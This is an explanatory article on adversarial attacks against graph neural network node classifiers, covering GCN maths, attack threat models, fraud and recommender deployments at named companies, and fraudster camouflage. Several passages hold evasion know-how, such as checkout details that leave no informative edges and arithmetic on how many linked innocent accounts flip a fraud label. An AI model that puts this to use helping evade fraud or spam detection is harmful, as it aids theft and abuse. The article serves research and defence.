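# Robustness of deep learning on graphs: why node classifiers are vulnerable and where they are deployed

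## How does a graph neural network label a node, and what counts as attacking it?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for data made up of linked items, such as accounts joined by friendships or papers joined by citations. One of its most common uses is node classification, in which people label a few of the items and the model predicts the labels of the rest. *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (Tanis, Giannella and colleagues, 2024) gives examples that include predicting a social-network user's interests and identifying the genes that drive a cancer. The model combines information from each item's neighbours, so its prediction about one account depends partly on data about other accounts. Research on robustness studies how much someone who tampers with those data can influence the predictions.

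In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), of the Technical University of Munich, gave three reasons to worry about attacks on these models. First, people were likely to use the models where adversaries are common, such as on the web, where spammers already planted false information in social networks and fraudsters already manipulated reviews. Second, researchers had shown that small, deliberate changes to other kinds of data could flip the labels that deep networks assigned. Third, nobody had studied whether the same was true of deep learning on graphs.

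These premises call for different kinds of evidence. Deployment records can show whether the models were used among adversaries, and experiments can show whether small changes flip labels. Zügner and colleagues did not assume the answer to the second question. Pooling might steady a prediction by drawing on more than one node's data, or it might let a manipulation of one node spread to many others. The claim that nobody had looked was close to true in 2018. They knew of work that injected noise into a clustering of domain-name queries, and of a study of adversarial features for an older kind of linked classifier, but of nothing on neural networks for graphs with node features. By 2026, there was enough published work for Ngo, Alom and colleagues to re-test seven attacks and eight defences in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*. It is still an open question how well all those studies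 measured what they set out to measure.

### From features and edges to a label

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Its adjacency matrix $A$ is a table with one row and one column per node; the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 if not. If edges have no direction, as with friendship, the matrix is symmetric. A node's degree is the number of edges it has. Each node also has features, a list of numbers that describe it, and these lists are the rows of the feature matrix $X$.

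Cora, a citation network that much of this research uses, illustrates the definitions. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) uses a version whose nodes are 2,708 papers and whose edges are 5,429 citation links. Each paper has 1,433 features, which record the words in it, and belongs to one of seven classes. The task is to train on the labels of 20 papers per class, 140 in all, and predict the others.

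A simple way to label a paper in a citation graph is to ignore the citations, which are the graph's edges, and use only the paper's own features. A multilayer perceptron, the standard feed-forward network, multiplies these features by a matrix of learned weights, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to get a score for each class.

Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) adds one operation to this. Before each multiplication by weights, it replaces every node's numbers with a weighted mix of its own and its neighbours' numbers. With two layers, the whole model is

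$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A}\,X\,W^{(0)}\right)W^{(1)}\right)$$

The formula reads most easily from the inside out. $X$ is the feature matrix. $\hat{A}$ does the mixing and is the only place where the edges enter. To build it, add a self-loop to every node (an edge from the node to itself, so that its own data stay in the mix) and divide each entry by the square roots of the two degrees involved:

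$$\hat{A}_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i\,\tilde d_j}} \quad \text{if } i=j \text{ or an edge joins } i \text{ and } j, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $\tilde d_i$ is the degree of node $i$ plus one for the self-loop. $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ are the learned weight matrices. ReLU is the step that sets negative numbers to zero. Softmax turns each node's class scores into positive numbers that add up to one, so that a row of $Z$ gives the probabilities of the classes for one node, and the largest entry is the prediction. Remove both copies of $\hat{A}$ and the multilayer perceptron is what remains.

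Training adjusts only the two weight matrices, to lower the cross-entropy summed over the labelled nodes. Cross-entropy is a penalty that grows as the model puts less probability on the right class. On Cora, where Kipf and Welling used 16 hidden units, the two matrices contain 23,040 weights in total, and the model applies the same weights to every node.

The mixing step is a simple case of message passing. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, says that in almost every GNN in current use, each node collects a message from each neighbour, combines the messages in a way that does not depend on their order, and updates its own state with the result. Architectures differ in how they carry out those steps. After two rounds, or layers, a node's state contains information only from nodes up to two edges away. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle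 for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, still count the GCN among the most widely used architectures. They describe the two-layer version as its most common form because deeper ones tend to over-smooth, as repeated mixing makes the nodes too alike to tell apart.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a platform's model has boiled each account down to a single fraud score, positive for suspicious and negative for innocent-looking. One account has a score of 0.4, and its three neighbours have 0.8, 0.6 and −0.2. A plain, unweighted mean over the four gives

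$$\frac{0.4 + 0.8 + 0.6 - 0.2}{4} = \frac{1.6}{4} = 0.4$$

which is positive, so the model labels the account fraudulent. A GCN would also weight by degree. The account has three edges, hence $\tilde d = 4$ with the self-loop. A neighbour that has three edges too enters with weight $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 4} = 1/4$, just as in the plain mean, while a neighbour with 99 edges enters with weight $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 100} = 1/20$. Well-connected neighbours count for less.

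The usual measure of a label's security is the classification margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The model misclassifies a node when its margin is below zero. If the legitimate class has a fixed score of zero and the account really is fraudulent, the account's margin is 0.4. An attacker who wants it to pass as legitimate has to lower the margin by more than 0.4, and every edge added to the account changes both the sum and the number of terms in the mean.

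### Why pooling helps, and when it does not

Averaging over neighbours works well when neighbours resemble each other. Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share a class, and heterophily is the opposite tendency. The most common measure, edge homophily, is the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. Node homophily is the share of a node's neighbours that have the same class as the node. In the example, if the signs of the scores match the true classes, the account and two of its three neighbours are fraudulent, so its node homophily is two thirds.

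On citation networks, where papers mostly cite papers on their own subject, the gain is large. Kipf and Welling ran the two-layer model with and without the mixing step and averaged over 100 random starts:

| Network | GCN accuracy (%) | Multilayer perceptron accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.5 | 55.1 |
| Citeseer | 70.3 | 46.5 |
| Pubmed | 79.0 | 71.4 |

The multilayer perceptron in the right-hand column takes no edges as input, so changing the edges cannot alter its predictions. However, it is less accurate than the GNN, by 26.4 points on Cora but only 7.6 on Pubmed. Whether a GNN is too fragile to use therefore depends partly on how much accuracy would be lost by replacing it with a perceptron on the graph in question.

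On heterophilous graphs, ignoring the edges may not reduce accuracy, though the effect is hard to predict. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) repeated the comparison on six such graphs. The GCN lost to the multilayer perceptron on Actor, Cornell, Wisconsin and Texas but still won on Squirrel and Chameleon, so heterophily alone evidently does not make a GCN the less accurate model.

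In fraud data, a single homophily figure for the whole graph can mislead. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Homophily Disparity in Graph Anomaly Detection*, computed homophily separately for normal and abnormal nodes and found it much lower for the abnormal ones. On two of the graphs, Weibo and T-Finance, leading detectors also did much worse on low-homophily nodes than on high-homophily ones. Where normal nodes are the great majority, the links among them dominate the whole-graph average and hide the difference. According to Bahi, fraudulent nodes have low homophily because fraudulent accounts attach themselves to legitimate ones for cover, and averaging over the neighbours then erases the signal. In such cases a carelessly designed graph model can do worse than a classifier that ignores the edges. These fraudsters are already changing the graph in the direction that hurts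 a GCN most, without an algorithm or any knowledge of the model.

### Known nodes, new nodes and the moment of attack

Researchers call an attack poisoning if the attacker tampers with the data before training or retraining, so that the model learns from corrupted data, and evasion if the tampering comes afterwards, when the model's weights are fixed. For example, a seller who posts fake reviews before a platform's monthly retraining is poisoning the model, while one who posts them the day after, hoping to get past the current model, is evading it.

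Which of the two is the natural threat depends on whether the test nodes are present during training. In transductive learning, they are already in the graph, with their features and edges but without their labels. In the Cora task, for example, training uses all 2,708 papers and all their citations, along with 140 labels. In inductive learning, the model has to label nodes that were absent from training. A platform that screens each day's new accounts needs an inductive model. Both kinds exist in practice, and *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) classifies published fake-account detectors partly by this distinction.

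In the transductive setting, the model trains and predicts on the same graph. An attacker who adds an edge to a test node therefore also changes the training data, because the model learns its weights using $\hat{A}$, which includes that edge. Zügner and colleagues concluded that a fair test must retrain the model on the altered graph, and they designed their attack accordingly. This makes the attack harder, because each change must still cause errors after the owner retrains the model on the altered graph.

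Evasion, in which the attacker changes the graph after training, fits the transductive setting badly. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) proves that any GNN trained transductively can be made perfectly robust to evasion without losing accuracy on clean data. The owner already has the clean graph, with every node that will ever need a label, and can store it and use it for every prediction in place of the incoming graph. The attacker's changes then have no effect on the predictions. This defense is worthless, however, because a model that ignores every change to the graph cannot handle genuine changes either. It also fails in an inductive setting, where new nodes are not in the stored copy.

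A training method can drift towards such a defence without anyone intending it, and so appear robust. Gosch and colleagues found that this largely explained earlier gains. *EvA* (2025), which presents an attack based on evolutionary search, likewise warns that transductive tests give a false sense of robustness. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) pairs evasion with inductive training for a similar reason, because a model must be able to cope with change if the graph can change at test time. Ngo and colleagues still train transductively, and report evasion and poisoning side by side. This does little harm for an undefended GCN, because the model recomputes its output from whatever edges it receives. But it may overstate how well a defence that learns from the clean test nodes resists evasion.

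### What the attacker changes, and where

A structure attack changes the edges between existing nodes, which are entries of $A$. For example, it might add a friendship between two unrelated accounts or remove a link between two members of a fraud ring. A feature attack changes entries of $X$ and leaves the edges alone. On Cora, that would mean adding a few words to a paper's text. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) studies a physical version, in which the attacker falsifies sensor readings but doesn't change the graph that connects the sensors. Its threat model is based on the judgement that this attack is more applicable to sensor networks than changing the graph.

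An injection attack adds new nodes with their own features and edges, as when a fraudster registers a batch of accounts and links them to an old one. *JANUS* (2025) formally distinguishes this from structure and feature attacks, which leave the set of nodes unchanged. Changing existing edges or features requires permission to modify them, as *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) points out, and large-scale changes can set off alarms. An attacker can usually open new accounts without any permission. Nodes can be injected during training or when the trained model is making predictions, and *PEANUT* (2026) cites NIPA as an example of the first and TDGIA as an example of the second.

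Some of these options are much harder for a real adversary than others, and most formal definitions don't account for this. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan observe that a fake account can write anything in its profile but has little control over its place in the network, because other users decide whether to accept its friend requests. Sending requests in bulk also brings refusals, and detectors use a low acceptance rate as a sign of a fake account. This obstacle mostly disappears where a link needs no consent, as with following a public account or reviewing a product. So adding the same number of edges may be easy on one platform and laborious on another.

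Pooling lets an attacker change a node's label either directly or through other nodes, a choice that does not exist when a classifier labels separate images. In a direct attack, the attacker alters the target node's own features or edges, as when a spammer edits the spam account. In an influencer attack, the attacker alters only other nodes, and message passing carries the effect to the target. Zügner and colleagues imagine a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts to change the label of another account that the fraudster does not control. Formally, they fix a set of attacker nodes and allow a change to an edge only if at least one end is in that set. With a two-layer GCN, the altered features or edges must lie within the two steps over which information reaches the target.

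Attacks also differ in their aims. A targeted attack aims to change the labels of chosen nodes. For example, a seller might want a fraud detector to label their shop as legitimate. Success is usually measured by the misclassification rate, the share of targeted nodes that the model labels wrongly. A global attack aims to lower accuracy over the whole test set, as a saboteur might do to make a rival's fraud filter useless in general. Success at one aim is weak evidence of success at the other, because a model could keep 99% of its accuracy and still mislabel the one account that matters to the attacker.

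### What the attacker knows, and how much is allowed

A white-box attacker, such as an employee who has copied the model's files, knows everything about the model, including its weights. An adaptive attack is one designed around the model's defence. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) presents a defence that removes suspicious edges from a graph before classification. It tests this defence against an attacker who has the edge detector, the learned settings that guide the removal and the final classifier.

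A grey-box attacker has the graph and the training labels but not the model. Someone who scrapes a public follower network and records which accounts the platform has banned is in roughly this position. Such an attacker can train a substitute model, called a surrogate, design an attack against it, and hope the attack also works on the real model. A black-box attacker has neither the model nor its training labels and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs, like a spammer who opens accounts to see which ones the platform bans.

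Papers use the terms "grey-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. Ngo and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who trains a surrogate on the victim's graph and labels. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* gives its attacker the same graph and labels but calls the setting black-box. A successful "black-box" attack may therefore come from someone who holds all of the defender's training data, so readers can't tell from the term alone what the attacker had.

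The last item is the budget, the greatest number of changes the attacker may make. For a graph with yes-or-no features, Zügner and colleagues write it as

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i}\left|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}\right| + \sum_{u<v}\left|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}\right| \le \Delta$$

where $X'$ and $A'$ are the altered matrices. Each flipped feature counts as one change, as does each added or deleted edge. For injection the natural limits are different. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) caps the number of new nodes and the number of edges each may have, so that ten new accounts with at most five links apiece could add no more than fifty edges.

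A budget that sounds small can allow large changes to a node's surroundings. In their tests on full GNNs, Zügner and colleagues allowed as many changes as the target's degree plus two. The account in the example has three neighbours, so the attacker could make five changes, enough to cut all its edges and connect it to two new neighbours. Budgets for global attacks are usually stated as a share of all edges and can allow even more. Gosch and colleagues calculate that a 5% budget on Cora-ML, a variant of Cora, permits 798 edge changes in a graph where the average node has 5.68 edges. Under a purely global limit, the attacker can concentrate these changes on a few neighbourhoods and rewire them completely. It is then doubtful that the original labels are still right, so Gosch and colleagues also cap the changes around each node.

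The number of changes doesn't measure how conspicuous they are, so Zügner and colleagues added two conditions. The altered graph had to keep nearly the same degree distribution as the original, and a node could gain a new feature only if that feature plausibly occurs with the ones it already had. For example, a paper on neural networks could not gain a word that never appears alongside the words it already contains.

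## Where are these models deployed, and who gains from fooling them?

Zügner and colleagues expected people to use deep learning on graphs where adversaries are common, and companies have since done so. Graph neural networks flag malicious accounts at the payment service Alipay, score fraud at China's largest bank, and help Snapchat and LinkedIn suggest friends and contacts to their users. But several well-known fraud detectors were prototypes that companies tested on past records, and the largest systems in production make recommendations rather than classify nodes.

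The best public evidence of deployment comes from papers by the companies' own engineers, who know whether a system ran. But a paper describes a system only as it was at the time of writing, and few companies announce that they have switched a model off. Fraud teams also have good reason to disclose little. When Capital One, a US bank, published *Spatio-Temporal Directed Graph Learning for Account Takeover Fraud Detection* (2025), it withheld even descriptive statistics about its data. Published papers therefore probably understate how many fraud teams use these models.

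### Payments and credit

Alipay is the clearest early case. *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Malicious Account Detection* (2020) describes a detector that the company ran on a platform with more than 400 million users, where it caught tens of thousands of malicious accounts a day. The graph joins accounts to the devices they use. The model uses the fact that one attacker's accounts share a small number of devices ("device aggregation") and tend to be active at the same times ("activity aggregation"). Attackers share devices because registering another account is nearly free, but giving each account its own phone is expensive.

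Li, Meng and Tan (2024), in *SEFraud*, report a deployment at the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the country's largest bank. Their graph is heterogeneous, meaning it has several types of node or edge, and the network learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The system also shows which features and edges mattered most to each prediction. This helps an investigator check the result, but anyone else who saw the explanations would learn which edges to avoid.

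A more recent paper, *Empowering Credit Risk Detection in Weixin Pay with Billion-Scale Deep Graph Learning* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2026), describes a credit risk model at Weixin Pay, the payment service in Tencent's messaging app (WeChat outside China). The nodes in its graph are users and risk events, such as an adverse credit record or a suspicious cash-out, and an edge appears when a user triggers an event. Edges have weights and timestamps, and the graph changes daily. The model outputs the probability that a user is a credit risk. All three of these systems score accounts, users or transactions for fraud or credit risk, so research on node classification applies directly to them.

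eBay's work is easy to mistake for a deployment. Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *xFraud*, built a graph from seven months of eBay data, in which each transaction has edges to its buyer, email address, shipping address and payment token. The model scores each transaction for fraud. At the time, however, eBay's business unit was filtering suspicious transactions with rules, and the paper discusses production only as a possibility.

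The xFraud results also show that much fraud can get through without any attack. At a strict threshold, 98% of the transactions the model flagged in the test data were fraudulent, but the researchers had kept only 1% of the legitimate transactions in those data. They estimate that with the rest included, about one in three transactions flagged at that threshold would be fraudulent, and the model would catch about a tenth of the fraud that reached it. They consider this acceptable because people review the flagged transactions. A looser threshold would catch more fraud but raise more false alarms.

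Speed was another obstacle at eBay, because a buyer at checkout will not wait long for a score. In *BRIGHT*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) moved part of the computation into a daily job. This job computes an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a node, for each known entity, such as an email address, device or card. When a purchase arrives, a one-layer network pools the stored embeddings of the entities involved. On a graphics processor, this cut the time within which 99% of requests finish from 251 to 73 milliseconds. On sampled eBay records, average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, was 44.2%, compared with 42.0% for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and here used no graph.

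Lu and colleagues measured accuracy and speed but not resistance to tampering, and they describe two of eBay's earlier graph models as prototypes. The two-part design also leaves a gap because a device new to a fraudster has no stored history until the next daily update, so several purchases made from it on the same day look unconnected. They acknowledge that daily updates are too slow where the links between payments change constantly.

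Other companies were at a similar stage when they reported. Capital One compared graph models with its production system, which used XGBoost, another decision-tree method. On tens of millions of sessions, a simple graph network gave most of the benefit, and more elaborate ones added little. Zhao (2023), a data scientist at the payments company Adyen, said these networks were promising for fraud detection but still challenging to adopt in production. Amazon, which sells tools for this purpose, demonstrates sub-second fraud detection on graphs with billions of nodes and edges in a post on its GraphStorm software, which appears in thenote.app's *Modernize fraud prevention*. The post is weak evidence that any bank has built such a system, because it shows only that a customer could.

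A fraud team may not need a GNN. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) compares models on Elliptic, a public dataset of Bitcoin transactions, and keeps every node from the test period out of training. The best single model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, trained on the 165 raw features. Its F1 score, which balances precision and recall, was 0.821, and every graph-based model scored lower. The paper recommends trying trees first and using a GNN only if it beats them on new data. This is only one dataset, and the eBay and Capital One results favor GNNs, but a company that skips the comparison could take on the risks of a graph model without detecting fraud any better.

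However, a fraud detection system can depend on the graph even without a neural network. *GraphFAS* (2026) describes a system that searches transaction networks for useful patterns and registers them as features for real-time use. The system has been in production for over two years and handles millions of starting nodes a day. In one cash-out scenario, its features were ten times as good as baseline methods at uncovering hidden fraud groups. A fraudster who changes the edges can change features like these, whatever model uses them.

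### Friends, posts and products

Snapchat, LinkedIn and Pinterest run graph networks on very large graphs, mostly for link prediction, which means predicting whether an edge will form. An edge might be a member clicking on a post or two people becoming friends. The network turns every node into an embedding, and the system looks for pairs with similar embeddings and shows the user a ranked list of suggestions.

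*GiGL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Snapchat used its graph-learning software in more than 35 product launches over two years. The company's graph first linked users who were friends, and later linked users only if they had interacted recently. The first launch in friend recommendation raised core measures, such as the number of new friendships, by 7% to 11.6%. Similarity search over the embeddings learned from the graph became the largest source of candidates for friend suggestions.

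LinkedIn's graph includes members, posts, jobs and companies. *LiGNN* (Borisyuk, He and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes edges for engagement (a member liked a post), affinity (a member has engaged with an author's posts before) and attributes (a member has a certain job). In live comparisons between users with and without the new models, clicks on ads rose by about 2%, and the share of job applications that got a positive reply within a week rose by 1%. Both papers include lessons from deployment, on subjects such as infrastructure, graph design and offline metrics, but neither set of lessons covers tampering.

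Pinterest users save images called pins to themed boards. In *Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Web-Scale Recommender Systems*, Ying, He and colleagues (2018) introduced PinSage, which computes an embedding for each pin from the graph of pins and boards. They reported better recommendations than comparable methods in offline tests, user studies and live experiments. *MultiBiSage* (2022) still used the deployed version of PinSage as its baseline. It added graphs of other interactions, six in all, and did significantly better than PinSage in offline tests of user engagement.

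Findings on node classification apply only partly to these recommenders. The pooling step is much the same, so a false edge can distort an embedding as it can distort a class score. But a recommendation has no correct class, so there is no classification margin to push below zero. The attacker succeeds by moving an item up or down a ranking. The embedding is also often just one input to a later model that produces the final ranking, and the other inputs may dampen the change.

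Snapchat's engineers reused embeddings from friend recommendation as extra features in models that detect bad actors and violations of community guidelines. Zhao and colleagues report improvements of 25.9% and 27.1% on two unnamed measures of bad-actor detection. An account's place in the friend graph can therefore influence whether Snapchat treats it as abusive, even though the graph network doesn't predict abuse. Someone who tampers with friendships to reach more people might also change the result of an abuse check.

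The table gives the size of each graph, where the company reported it, and the status of the system at the time of writing.

| Source | Nodes | Scale | Output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Malicious Account Detection* | Accounts, devices | Platform with over 400 million users | Malicious or not, per account | In production at Alipay |
| Liu, Zong and colleagues | Users, risk events | Billions of nodes and edges | Credit-risk score per user | In use at Weixin Pay |
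| Rao and colleagues | Transactions, buyers, cards, emails, addresses | 1.1 billion nodes, 3.7 billion edges | Fraud score per transaction | Tested on past eBay data |
| Lu and colleagues | As above, plus devices, phones and IP addresses | 56.7 million nodes, 153.9 million edges in training | Fraud score per transaction | Tested on past eBay data |
| Zhao and colleagues | Users | About 900 million nodes, 16.8 billion edges | User embeddings | In production at Snapchat |
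| Borisyuk and colleagues | Members, posts, jobs, companies and others | Up to 100 billion nodes, several hundred billion edges | Embeddings for ranking | In production at LinkedIn |
| Ying and colleagues | Pins, boards | 3 billion nodes, 18 billion edges | Pin embeddings | In production at Pinterest |

These systems differ from a two-layer GCN on Cora in design as well as size. Bahi observes that the architectures at the top of public leaderboards are seldom deployed. Snapchat began with GraphSAGE, which pools a sample of each node's neighbours, and later moved to attention, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. LinkedIn runs random walks from each node and samples the neighbours within two steps that the walks reach most often. A new edge can affect a prediction only if the sampler picks it, so an attacker who cannot see the sampling cannot be sure that adding an edge will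 have any effect.

The graphs also change constantly. Snapchat recomputes its friend embeddings every day, and LinkedIn updates some of its embeddings soon after a member clicks or connects. These companies have to accept new nodes and edges, including those an attacker has made, so they can't protect themselves by answering every query from a stored clean copy.

### What a payment fraudster can change

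A thief who buys goods with a stolen card profits whenever the detector fails to flag the purchase. A dishonest borrower profits from a good credit score, and a money launderer profits when nobody questions a transfer. These aims fit a targeted attack much better than a global one.

In eBay's graph, every purchase is a new node, and the buyer chooses many of its edges by entering an email address, a card and a shipping address at checkout. An ordinary fraudulent purchase is therefore what the attack literature would call a small injection attack, even if the thief doesn't know that eBay uses a graph.

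Some of these edges are very easy to create. Rao and colleagues describe a purchase that their model can hardly handle, in which a guest checks out with a newly registered email address, a café's internet connection and a card that eBay has never seen, and has the goods sent to a public forwarding warehouse. None of these details links the purchase to a useful history, so the network has little information to combine. The buyer succeeds by leaving out informative edges, unlike many laboratory attacks, which add misleading ones.

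Other changes are expensive or impossible. Using a separate device for every account costs money, which is why Alipay's detector checks for shared devices. A customer cannot delete past purchases from a company's records. At Weixin Pay, the platform adds the edge between a user and a risk event, so the user can avoid the edge only by not triggering the event. An experiment that lets the attacker remove any edge would greatly overstate what a borrower could do on Weixin Pay.

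Edges to reputable nodes take time to build, but a thief can acquire them by stealing a card with its owner's record of honest purchases, or by hijacking an account with its owner's devices, contacts and history. Account takeover, which Capital One's model is meant to detect, would therefore give an attacker the means for an influencer attack.

Fraudsters usually see little of a private payment graph. They know their own accounts and purchases and can observe which payments go through, but they can't see other customers' cards and devices. This makes them black-box attackers unless an insider helps them. Bitcoin's ledger, by contrast, is public, and anyone can send a small payment to any address without the recipient's consent. A launderer can therefore see every transaction in the graph and add new ones for a fee, but can't erase old ones or see the investigator's labels.

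### What a spammer or a seller can change

On social networks, those who gain from a wrong output include spammers, scammers and people who sell fake accounts. They want their accounts to escape detection and reach real users. They can freely link their own accounts to each other, but they need a stranger's consent to form a friendship, an obstacle Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe. Snapchat's switch to recent interactions creates another obstacle, because a friendship drops out of the graph if the two users stop interacting.

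Design choices that have nothing to do with security can make tampering easier or harder. To suggest contacts, LinkedIn gives the connection between members $u$ and $v$ the weight

$$w_{uv} = \frac{\text{number of connections that } u \text{ and } v \text{ share}}{\sqrt{\text{number of } u\text{'s connections}}\;\sqrt{\text{number of } v\text{'s connections}}}$$

Suppose that two ordinary members have 400 connections each and share 40 of them. Their connection has a weight of 40/400, or 0.1. If five fake accounts connect only to each other, each has four connections and every pair shares three, so each connection has a weight of 3/4. If a stranger with no shared connections then accepts an invitation from one of them, that connection has a weight of zero. A spammer can therefore create heavily weighted connections without anyone's help, but only between fake accounts. The spammer wants connections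 to real members, and these gain weight only when the two accounts have contacts in common.

LinkedIn also adds artificial edges to its graph. New or inactive members have few connections, so a graph network has little information to pool for them. Borisyuk and colleagues therefore link nodes with few connections to similar, well-connected ones, and found that about 50 artificial edges per node worked best. For members, they judge similarity from embeddings of profile text. A fake account with a carefully copied profile might then receive information from dozens of popular members, none of whom has accepted an invitation. Borisyuk and colleagues introduced the method to improve recommendations for less active members and don't report this kind of abuse, but the method weakens the assumption that someone who controls only a profile cannot affect the edges.

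Snapchat now searches for friend suggestions using the embeddings of a user's existing friends, because the user's own embedding gave too narrow a range of candidates. If a user accepts a fake account as a friend, that account's embedding can become one of the search queries. A single accepted request could therefore affect whom the system suggests next. Other friends' embeddings and the later ranking model would limit the effect.

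Creators, sellers and advertisers have a motive to fool content and product recommenders because they want more exposure for themselves or less for a rival. The edges in these graphs are often the easiest to create. On Pinterest, a user creates an edge by saving a pin to a board, and no one else has to agree. A seller with many accounts can create boards that place a product next to popular pins. The seller can also see part of the real graph through public boards, though not the embeddings or the final ranking model.

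Fake clicks do not always create edges, however. Snapchat joined two short videos only if their Jaccard index was high enough. This index is the number of people who engaged with both videos divided by the number who engaged with at least one. Suppose a creator has 1,000 fake accounts and uses all of them on a new video and an existing one. If 1,000 real people have engaged with the existing video, the index is 1,000/2,000, or 0.5. If a million have, it is 1,000/1,001,000, or about 0.001. The creator can easily attach the new video to an obscure one but would need far more accounts to attach it to a hit. Snapchat's engineers chose this rule to stop very popular videos from dominating the graph, and it may also protect those videos from tampering.

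### Uses with few opponents

Some deployments have no obvious attacker. Zhao and colleagues mention Google's use of graph networks to forecast travel times. The edges in such a model come from the road network, so an attacker can't add one by opening an account. Someone could send false traffic readings, which would be a feature attack, but few people would profit from a slightly wrong arrival time. Bahi gives examples with even less reason to worry, including weather forecasts and predictions of whether a molecule stops bacteria from growing, where no opponent is secretly changing the molecule's bonds.

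Errors still matter in these fields, but bad luck and unusual data cause them more often than malice does. An attack can show how the worst five edge changes affect a model, but it gives little evidence of how often such changes would occur by chance. The worst case is more relevant to a bank or a social network, because someone may be trying to find it.

### How real fraudsters disguise themselves

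Fraudsters were already changing graph data to avoid detection when researchers began to build defences. *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (2020), which introduced the detector CARE-GNN, describes two kinds of camouflage. In feature camouflage, fraudsters alter their own content, such as by adding special characters to a review so that a text-based spam filter misreads it. In relation camouflage, they connect themselves to honest users or products, such as by posting ordinary reviews among the fake ones, which lowers their homophily. CARE-GNN tries to select useful neighbours before pooling their information. According to the paper, designing a detector that captures every disguise exactly is impractical because real fraudsters adapt quickly.

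eBay's experience suggests that some of them are also patient. Rao and colleagues write that defaulters "cultivate" a set of accounts for many months to gain the platform's trust before they attack. They recommend using old as well as recent data for this reason. One of their cases shows how hard it is to confirm such a plan. Fraudulent and legitimate purchases by various buyers all went to the same warehouse address. eBay's experts thought that the buyers might have been building up innocent histories, but also that some victims might not yet have reported the fraud. They needed more evidence to decide.

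The strongest figures come from WeChat Pay. *Grad* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes fraudsters who build up a normal-looking transaction history, connect with honest users, and commit fraud only rarely and at random times, a tactic it calls "Adaptive Camouflage". By the paper's measure, the similarity between fraudulent and honest users was 83.2% on WeChat Pay, but only 41.8% in a public Amazon dataset often used to test fraud detectors.

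The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the two datasets record different things about their users. A high similarity also does not prove deliberate disguise, since fraudsters could look like everyone else if the platform records little that would set them apart. But the behaviour that Yang and colleagues describe fits what eBay reported, and fraudsters could carry it out with a few months of small, honest payments.

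Yang and colleagues argue that detectors designed for the milder camouflage in public data average away the weak signals that remain on a real payment platform. Their method, which generates extra edges between similar users, improved average precision by up to 43.95% over existing detectors. If they are right, a detector that does well on the Amazon data could perform poorly on a live payment network even without an algorithmic attack.

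## Why can one added edge change a node's label?

When Zügner and colleagues began their work in 2018, it was unclear whether pooling made a node more or less vulnerable. Later tests on small citation graphs found that, for most nodes, adding one well-chosen edge can change the label an undefended GCN assigns. This is largely because a GCN takes an average, usually over only a few inputs, so one extreme input can change the result a lot.

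### How far one bad input moves an average

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, explain the weakness with the breakdown point, a measure from robust statistics. It is the smallest share of bad inputs that can move a result without limit. Suppose a node pools $n$ genuine inputs, its own included, and an attacker adds $m$ more that can take any value. The breakdown point is the lowest value of

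$$\frac{m}{n+m}$$

at which the attacker can push the output as far as they like. For a mean, one bad input is enough, so the breakdown point is $1/(n+1)$, the lowest possible value. The median is the middle value, and it stays within the range of the genuine inputs as long as they are the majority. The attacker has to add as many bad inputs as there are genuine ones, which gives a breakdown point of 1/2.

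The fraudulent account from the earlier example has a score of 0.4 and neighbours with 0.8, 0.6 and −0.2, which gives a plain mean of 0.4. Now the attacker links it to a very innocent-looking account with a score of −2.4:

$$\frac{0.4+0.8+0.6-0.2-2.4}{5} = \frac{-0.8}{5} = -0.16$$

The mean is now negative, so the classifier labels the account legitimate. The median of the original four scores is 0.5, halfway between 0.4 and 0.6. Adding the fifth score lowers it only to 0.4, so the label would stay the same if the classifier used the median.

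An account with more neighbours is harder to shift. Take one with 20 inputs that also average 0.4, so that they sum to 8. Three links to accounts with −2.4 lower the mean to 0.8/23, or about 0.03, which is still positive. A fourth brings it to −1.6/24, or about −0.07. In general, if the genuine inputs average $\mu$ and each added neighbour has a score of $-s$, the label flips when the number of added links $k$ satisfies

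$$k > \frac{n\mu}{s}$$

In both examples, the attacker succeeds when the added neighbours make up more than a seventh of all the inputs. One added link is enough for the small account, where it makes up a fifth of the inputs, but not for the large account, where it makes up a twenty-first. The number of links the attacker needs therefore grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

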